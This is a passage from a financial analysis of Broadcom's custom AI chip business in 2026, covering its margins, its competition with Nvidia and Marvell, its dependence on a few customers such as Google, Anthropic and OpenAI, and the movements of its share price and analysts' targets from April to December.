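| Operating margin | 65.5% | 66.4% | 67.3% | 67.9% | 66% |

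Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, gross margin fell by 3.4 percentage points. Operating expenses fell by 5.7 points as a share of revenue, so operating margin rose.

Almost all of that year's fall in gross margin came from selling proportionally less software. Software has a gross margin of about 94%, and its share of revenue dropped from 43% to 30%. If software's margin was the same in 2025, semiconductors had a margin of about 67% in both quarters:

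- third quarter of 2025: 43% × 94% + 57% × 67% ≈ 79%
- third quarter of 2026: 30% × 94% + 70% × 67% ≈ 75%

Memory costs had more effect in the later quarters. In the third quarter of fiscal 2026, the semiconductor margin fell from about 70% to 67%, which explains most of the two-point drop in the company's gross margin. Broadcom's guidance implies about 66% for the fourth quarter.

Broadcom's semiconductor gross margin was about 67% in the third quarter. Statementdog's transcript also contains a figure of 76%, which Thuener gave in her prepared remarks and corrected later in the call. The corrected figure matches the accounts. Software contributed about $8.2 billion of the $22.2 billion gross profit, which leaves $14.0 billion on $20.8 billion of semiconductor sales, or 67%.

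The adjusted figures make Broadcom look more profitable because they exclude the shares it gives employees, which cost $2.0 billion in the third quarter. That is almost as much as all its adjusted operating expenses, and most of it went to research staff. Including this cost lowers the operating margin from 68% to 61%, compared with 51% a year earlier on the same basis. Under standard accounting rules, which also include costs from past acquisitions, Broadcom's operating margin was 54% and Nvidia's was 67%.

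Tan expects to sustain the operating margin even if gross margin keeps falling. That will get harder, because operating expenses are already down to 7% of revenue and can't shrink much further. A simple projection for fiscal 2027 combines $115 billion of AI revenue with $52 billion from the rest of the company, the rate in the fourth-quarter guidance. It keeps the semiconductor margin at 66% and operating expenses at $2.4 billion a quarter:

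- gross profit: 66% × $132 billion + 94% × $35 billion ≈ $120 billion, or 72% of revenue
- operating expenses: about $10 billion, or 6% of revenue
- operating margin: about 66%

Tan's expectation is therefore realistic for fiscal 2027 only if expenses hardly grow while Broadcom develops several new generations of chips. Each further one-point drop in the semiconductor margin would lower the operating margin by about 0.8 points.

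### Competition from Nvidia and Marvell

Tan claims that custom chips cost half as much as GPUs, but Broadcom's lower margins would explain only part of that saving. At a gross margin of 75%, Nvidia charges $4 for a product that costs $1 to make. At 67%, Broadcom charges about $3, so its chips would be 25% cheaper if they cost the same to make. Broadcom's margins are lower on XPUs than on networking chips, and at an assumed XPU margin of 60% the saving would be 38%. The rest would have to come from a design that does the same work with less silicon or memory. The customer also has to pay its own chip designers, which reduces the saving.

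Nvidia could eliminate the 25% difference by cutting its prices until its margin matched Broadcom's, and it would still be very profitable. It has already forecast a lower gross margin of 71–72% for the quarter ending in January 2027, according to secwatch.observer. Nvidia also has more money than Broadcom to help customers with financing. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the October quarter, about twice the $13.7 billion Broadcom generated in free cash flow in its third quarter.

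Broadcom and Nvidia also compete for supplies. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the October quarter. Broadcom's purchase commitments were $128 billion in early May and have probably grown since, but Nvidia is clearly the more important customer for many of the same manufacturers.

Marvell's business is closer to Broadcom's. It has worked with Amazon on the Trainium accelerators, and it sells SerDes circuits, switches and signal processors for optical links. But it is much smaller, with revenue of roughly $8 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026. Broadcom's AI revenue was slightly higher than that in just the quarter ending at about the same time. Marvell's reported order from Google is more worrying for Broadcom than the order's size suggests, because Google has worked with Broadcom for a decade and still wanted another designer besides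 MediaTek.

### Could customers do without Broadcom?

With customer-owned tooling, a customer employs its own engineers for the physical design, licenses SerDes and other ready-made circuits, and orders wafers, memory and packaging directly. It keeps the profit that Broadcom would have earned, but also bears the cost of any mistake.

Tan argues that customers and rival designers can't match Broadcom's speed. In September he described the company's technology and its record of taking TPUs into production without redesigns as "very deep moats for any competitor to cross". OpenAI's first chip supports his claim, since OpenAI had never made a chip before and, with Broadcom's help, reached tape-out in what it believes is record time.

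However, the possible saving grows with every gigawatt a customer buys. A customer buying 5 gigawatts a year at $11.5 billion per gigawatt would pay Broadcom about $58 billion, of which $35 billion would be gross profit at the assumed 60% margin. Broadcom's whole semiconductor business has operating expenses of about $5 billion a year, excluding stock-based compensation. Even a customer that had to match all of that spending would save money, provided it could make equally good chips on time.

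A delay could cost more than the saving. At Tan's figure of $30 billion a year from each gigawatt, losing 5 gigawatts for six months would cost $75 billion in revenue. Tan's figure is generous, though. At $10 billion a year per gigawatt, the same delay would cost $25 billion, less than one year's saving. A customer might also suffer the delay only with its first chip but benefit from the saving in every later generation.

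Some companies already design AI chips with less help from Broadcom, or none. Google designs the compute die and buys the memory itself for the TPU it is developing with MediaTek, a partial form of customer-owned tooling. Amazon developed Trainium without Broadcom, and the chip is good enough for Anthropic to use alongside TPUs. AI could also make it easier for customers to build up their own design teams. OpenAI's models have already helped with the design of its chip.

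In September, Vivek Arya of Bank of America asked why Google wasn't taking more of Broadcom's chips when it kept saying it was short of supply. Tan talked about Anthropic and OpenAI instead. Google might not be taking more because Broadcom's supply is limited, or because Google prefers to use several chip designers.

Broadcom takes the threat of customer-owned tooling more seriously in its June quarterly report than Tan does. The company lists it among the reasons customers might cancel or reduce orders, and warns that demand for XPUs could fall as a result.

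Google and Meta are the most likely to try working without Broadcom on a large scale, because they have experienced chip teams and can pay suppliers in advance. Anthropic and OpenAI would have more to lose by leaving, because they would need to find their own wafers and memory and might lose the guarantees that make it easier to borrow for chips.

### Dependence on six customers

Tan sees some advantage in having few customers. He said in September that the vast majority of demand for AI computing came from the developers of the most advanced models, and that he was glad to have "only six customers to deal with" while so many parts were scarce. Broadcom can check each customer's building sites and plan supplies around a small number of designs.

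Broadcom relies on a few large customers, so a few decisions by them can change its results. According to its quarterly report, its five largest end customers accounted for about 45% of revenue in the quarter that ended on 3 May 2026, up from 40% a year earlier. One distributor, a company that resells chips, accounted for 42%, up from 29%. The two percentages may overlap, because the distributor may be selling to the same end customers. The rapid growth in the distributor's share suggests that many of Broadcom's AI chips reach their users through it.

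XPUs made up 41% of company revenue in the third quarter. If revenue from software and other semiconductors stays at the level of the fourth-quarter guidance, XPUs will make up about half in fiscal 2027. Anthropic alone could account for about 35%, based on 5 gigawatts at $11.5 billion per gigawatt, compared with 40% for Broadcom's five largest customers combined in early 2025.

Broadcom also depends on Google for more than Google's own purchases, because Anthropic uses Google's TPU. If Google gives a future inference chip to MediaTek or Marvell, Broadcom could lose orders from both Google and Anthropic. TPU revenue of $58 billion from Anthropic and at least $20 billion from Google would make up about two-thirds of the AI revenue that Broadcom forecasts for fiscal 2027.

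All four customers that Broadcom has named also use other companies' accelerators. Even Google offers Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems in its cloud. Switching still takes time, because developers have to adapt their software and data centres to another chip. A customer would find it easier to leave Broadcom out of its next expansion than to replace chips it already has. Broadcom's forecasts of doubling revenue depend on winning those expansions.

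Having alternatives gives these customers bargaining power. Broadcom warned in the same quarterly report that its largest customers had made "greater demands" on prices and contract terms, including requests to lease XPUs or whole racks instead of buying them. It also said that agreed prices often apply however much the customer buys, and that customers sometimes buy less than Broadcom expects. A customer can therefore get a large-order price on a smaller order, while Broadcom remains committed to its own suppliers.

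## The share price from April to December 2026

Broadcom published its notice about Google and Anthropic on Monday, 6 April, after the stock market closed. Its shares rose about 3% in after-hours trading, according to Reuters, and closed 6.2% higher on Tuesday.

These two rises don't add up to 9%, because both start from Monday's close of $314.43. Few investors trade in the evening, so the price at that hour is only a first estimate. Most of them reacted on Tuesday, when 33 million Broadcom shares changed hands, compared with 12 million on Monday, according to the daily prices published by Stock Alarm. Broadcom's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026) puts the number of shares at about 4.735 billion, which gives the change in market value:

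- before the news: $314.43 × 4.735 billion ≈ $1,489 billion
- in extended trading: 3% of $1,489 billion ≈ $45 billion
- by Tuesday's close: $19.54 × 4.735 billion ≈ $93 billion

The general market explains almost none of Broadcom's rise. Reuters' *Wall Street closes mixed, with signs of progress* (2026) reported gains that day of 0.08% for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and 0.10% for the Nasdaq Composite. The S&P 500 fell as much as 1.2% over the war with Iran before recovering late in the session, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday 4/7/2026* (2026). Chip shares did better than most, so a small part of Broadcom's rise may be due to the sector.

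### How much of the April news was new?

Investors had known the outline for a month before the April notice. When Tan forecast more than $100 billion of AI chip revenue on 4 March, he also mentioned more than 3 gigawatts for Anthropic, only slightly less than the 3.5 gigawatts in the notice. The shares rose 4.8% the day after the forecast, adding about $72 billion to Broadcom's value. Trading that day was the heaviest between late January and mid-April.

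The shares then lost that gain, falling to $293.41 on 30 March, and on 6 April they were still $3 below their price before the forecast. TIKR's *Broadcom Stock Climbs 6% After Securing Google AI Chip Supply Deal* attributes the weakness to worries about AI spending and rising energy costs. The shares closed at $333.97 on 7 April, only $1.20 above their close on 5 March. Investors were therefore paying about as much for Broadcom with the two agreements as they had with the forecast alone, although the war had since made them more nervous.

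The Google agreement was the newer part of the news. Matt Britzman, an analyst at the British investment firm Hargreaves Lansdown, thought the deals should ease some of the nervousness about competition for TPU orders. Citi went further and estimated that Broadcom's AI revenue could exceed $130 billion, still more than the $115 billion Tan forecast in September.

### Seaport's downgrade

On 8 April Jay Goldberg of Seaport Research lowered his rating on Broadcom from "buy" to "neutral". He argued that Broadcom, like Nvidia, was being drawn into financing its customers, and cited the phrase "operational and financial partners" in the April notice, according to Webull's *This Broadcom Analyst Is No Longer Bullish Despite Google Agreement*. He also doubted that all the announced data centres could expand on schedule, and thought that other analysts' forecasts already included Broadcom's growth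 in full.

The shares nevertheless rose another 5% that day, as a truce between the United States and Iran lifted the whole market. Lapshin (2026) reported that 50 analysts recommended buying the shares, while three, including Goldberg, rated them neutral.

Goldberg was right about the financing, since Broadcom guaranteed Anthropic's lease payments to lenders two months later. But an investor who sold on his advice at the close on 8 April would have missed a 37% rise by 3 June.

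### The record and the fall in June

The shares reached a record of $495 during trading on 3 June and closed at about $479, hours before Broadcom reported its second-quarter results. The next day they fell 12.6% to $418.91, their steepest one-day fall in more than a year, according to the Miami Herald. Based on the 4.758 billion shares outstanding at the end of May, Broadcom lost about $287 billion in market value, three times the gain of 7 April. Before the market opened, the shares had been down more than 14%, a loss of over $315 billion, Singh and Kachwala reported for Reuters.

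The results were good, but Tan only repeated his forecast of more than $100 billion for fiscal 2027, which investors had expected him to raise. The investment bank TD Cowen said this was likely to disappoint in a market "clamoring for material beats and raises", according to The Daily Upside's *Broadcom selloff shows breaking records isn’t enough*. Tan's remark that Google would use several suppliers added to the disappointment.

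The Miami Herald thought the bigger blow was his statement that Broadcom would sell only chips, not racks. Anyone who had counted on rack sales to Anthropic had to lower their revenue estimates, though not necessarily their profit estimates.

Most analysts became more optimistic that day. At least 22 raised their price targets (estimates of what the shares will be worth, usually in about a year), bringing the median to $500, according to BNN Bloomberg (2026). JPMorgan raised its target from $500 to $580, as Newsquawk's *Sell-side on Broadcom (AVGO) post-earnings* records, and BNP Paribas Exane went to $640. Analysts and shareholders reacted in opposite directions because the shares had gained 52% since 6 April. That gain had brought the price close to the analysts' old targets, but it also meant the shares were already priced for better news than shareholders got.

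### From July to December

The table compares later prices with the close of $314.43 on 6 April, just before Broadcom announced the agreements.

| Date (2026) | Share price | Change since 6 April |
|---|---|---|
| 16 April | $398.47 | +27% |
| 3 June | about $479 | +52% |
| 4 June | $418.91 | +33% |
| 9 June | $396.60 | +26% |
| 19 August | $364.52 | +16% |
| 27 November | about $312 | −1% |
| 3 December | $344.08 | +9% |

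In July the shares jumped when Broadcom and Apple extended an agreement on custom chips through 2031, according to The Standard's *S&P 500, Nasdaq close sharply higher as Broadcom rallies*. In mid-July they were still a fifth below their record, which TechNews attributed to MediaTek taking TPU orders and to investors moving their money into companies whose products were in short supply. In August the shares fell nearly 4% on news that Marvell had won an order from Google, according to CFi.CN. StockStory's *Why Broadcom (AVGO) stock is trading lower today* (2026) gives the price on 19 August.

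The September forecasts of $115 billion and $230 billion had surprisingly little effect on the share price, even though they implied that AI revenue would double again in fiscal 2028. Yahoo Finance reported that the shares slipped because Broadcom's revenue guidance for the next quarter was below Wall Street's expectations. It put the shares about 23% below their high of the past year, which implies a price of roughly $370 to $380, slightly higher than in mid-August. Investors may have already assumed such growth, or doubted that customers could pay for it.

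Broadcom's shares were more volatile in November. AktienCheck's *Broadcom-Aktie* (2026) reports that they jumped 18% in the week Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. It cites Benzinga for calling this Broadcom's best week ever relative to Nvidia. Rothschild Redburn then downgraded the shares, which fell on two consecutive trading days. International Business Times' *Broadcom Drops for Second Day* (2026) attributed the fall to the downgrade, doubts about AI spending and the turmoil at Nvidia. Journalists used the same event to explain both a large rise and a fall within days, which is a reason to treat such explanations with caution.

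The next fall has a clearer cause. On 20 November Ming-Chi Kuo reported that Google had cut its planned orders of the 8i series, and Broadcom's shares fell more than 12%, according to 三立新聞網's *【美股盤前】郭明錤爆Google大砍TPU訂單！博通股價崩12%* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. A one-fifth cut by Google would cost Broadcom 3–7% of its fiscal 2027 AI revenue. The shares may have fallen by more than that because investors feared that Google would also buy less in later years, or because they trusted Tan's forecasts less.

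The shares closed at about $312 on Friday, 27 November, slightly below their price before the April announcement. This price is calculated from Morgan Stanley's new price target of $505, which was 62% above the close. *Broadcom-Aktie trotz KI-Boom 37% unter Allzeithoch* (2026) puts the shares 37% below their all-time high, which also gives about $312 for a high of $495.

Morgan Stanley analyst Joseph Moore published that target on 30 November, when he replaced Nvidia with Broadcom as his top chip pick. The shares rose 4–5% that day (Faisal, 2026, *Morgan Stanley Dethrones Nvidia, Names Broadcom Its Top Chip Pick*). They closed at $344.08 on 3 December, about 30% below the record and within 1% of where they had started the year.

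### What the optimists and sceptics assume

Moore bases his argument on Broadcom's customers and on how cheap its shares have become. He considers the TPU competitive enough to keep at least its present market share, and he sees little risk to Broadcom from US export restrictions or openly available AI models, according to 金融界's *摩根士丹利将博通列为半导体行业首选股，取代英伟达，目标价505美元* (2026). He does not claim that custom chips are generally better than GPUs. For the industry as a whole, he worries most that land and power will become scarcer than chips.

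中财网's *摩根士丹利AI芯片首选换博通 估值仅10倍潜力巨大* (2026) gives Moore's valuation as 10.7 times Broadcom's expected earnings for 2028, at a share price of about $318. This ratio is the share price divided by a year's earnings per share. In June the shares traded at 29.9 times expected earnings, compared with 61.7 times for Marvell. The June ratio normally refers to the next twelve months, when Broadcom is expected to earn much less than in 2028, so comparing the two ratios exaggerates how much cheaper the shares have become. The 3 December price is about 21 times the earnings that analysts expected in June.

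Moore's figures reveal what his target requires:

- $318 ÷ 10.7 ≈ $29.70 of earnings per share in 2028
- $505 ÷ $29.70 ≈ 17 times those earnings

The next table estimates how much AI revenue Broadcom would need for that. It adds $52 billion of other revenue, keeps the operating margin at 66%, deducts an assumed 15% for interest and tax, and divides the rest by 4.758 billion shares. Like Broadcom's adjusted figures, it leaves out the cost of shares given to employees.

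| AI revenue in fiscal 2028 | Earnings per share | Share price at 12 times earnings | Share price at 17 times earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| $115 billion (no growth after fiscal 2027) | $19.70 | $236 | $335 |
| $200 billion | $29.70 | $357 | $505 |
| $230 billion (Tan's forecast) | $33.30 | $399 | $565 |

On these assumptions, Broadcom would need AI revenue of about $200 billion to justify Moore's target, 13% less than Tan forecasts. Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein is slightly more optimistic, with a target of $575, according to dpa-AFX's *BERNSTEIN RESEARCH stuft Broadcom auf 'Outperform'* (2026). The average target fell only slightly, from $524 in late June to about $516 in early December, although the share price fell considerably over that period.

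In June, Macquarie lowered its rating on Broadcom to neutral and its target from $513 to $437. Its analysts expected Broadcom's share of Google's TPU spending to fall from about 95% in 2026 to 65% by 2028 (Asuncion, 2026, *Broadcom Just Got Downgraded by a Major Bank to a $437 Target*). Google's spending would have to grow by 46% by then to keep Broadcom's TPU revenue from Google level. Google's production plans suggest that spending will grow much faster.

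A smaller share of Google's orders would also have a limited effect on the overall forecast. Google's TPU purchases can make up at most about $56 billion of the $230 billion in AI revenue forecast for fiscal 2028. If Tan assumed that Broadcom would keep 95% of Google's business and it kept only 65%, AI revenue would fall short by about $18 billion, or 8%. That shortfall alone would still leave more revenue than Moore's target requires.

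Goldberg's doubts are more serious for the valuation, because Anthropic and OpenAI account for most of the growth and both depend on outside money. If they could not finance or install the chips, AI revenue might stay close to its 2027 level, and the shares would be worth about $335 even at 17 times earnings. That is close to the price on 3 December, but it doesn't prove that investors expect growth to stop. They may expect $200 billion but pay only 12 times earnings, because Broadcom might have to pay on its guarantees or because 2028 is far away.

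### What the price shows about the April agreements

The share price move on 7 April is the best evidence of how investors judged the announcement, because little other news about Broadcom came out between the closes on 6 and 7 April and the wider market hardly moved. It shows that investors found the announcement better than they had expected. It doesn't measure the full value of the agreements, since the price on 6 April already included whatever investors expected from them.

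The $93 billion rise in Broadcom's market value does not show which agreement mattered more, because Broadcom announced both in one notice. But a rough estimate of the profit from Anthropic's part suggests that Google's was important. If Broadcom earns $11.5 billion to $15 billion of revenue per gigawatt at an assumed gross margin of 60%, Anthropic's 3.5 gigawatts would bring in $24 billion to $32 billion of gross profit. The rise in market value was about three to four times that, and investors had known about most of those gigawatts since March. They were probably paying mainly for the prospect of more TPU generations with Google, and for confidence that Broadcom would keep its place in the programme.

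Share prices from later months are much weaker evidence of the agreements' effect. By 27 November the shares had lost all their gains since 6 April, but in the meantime investors had also learned about MediaTek's and Marvell's work for Google, Broadcom's guarantees and its falling gross margin. The shares might have been even lower without the agreements.

Shareholders also couldn't see the prices, minimum purchases or penalties in the contracts, so their trades aren't evidence of whether Broadcom negotiated good terms. Lenders to Anthropic's first gigawatt demanded a higher interest rate on the debt without Broadcom's support, which is a more direct measure than the share price of whether Anthropic will pay.
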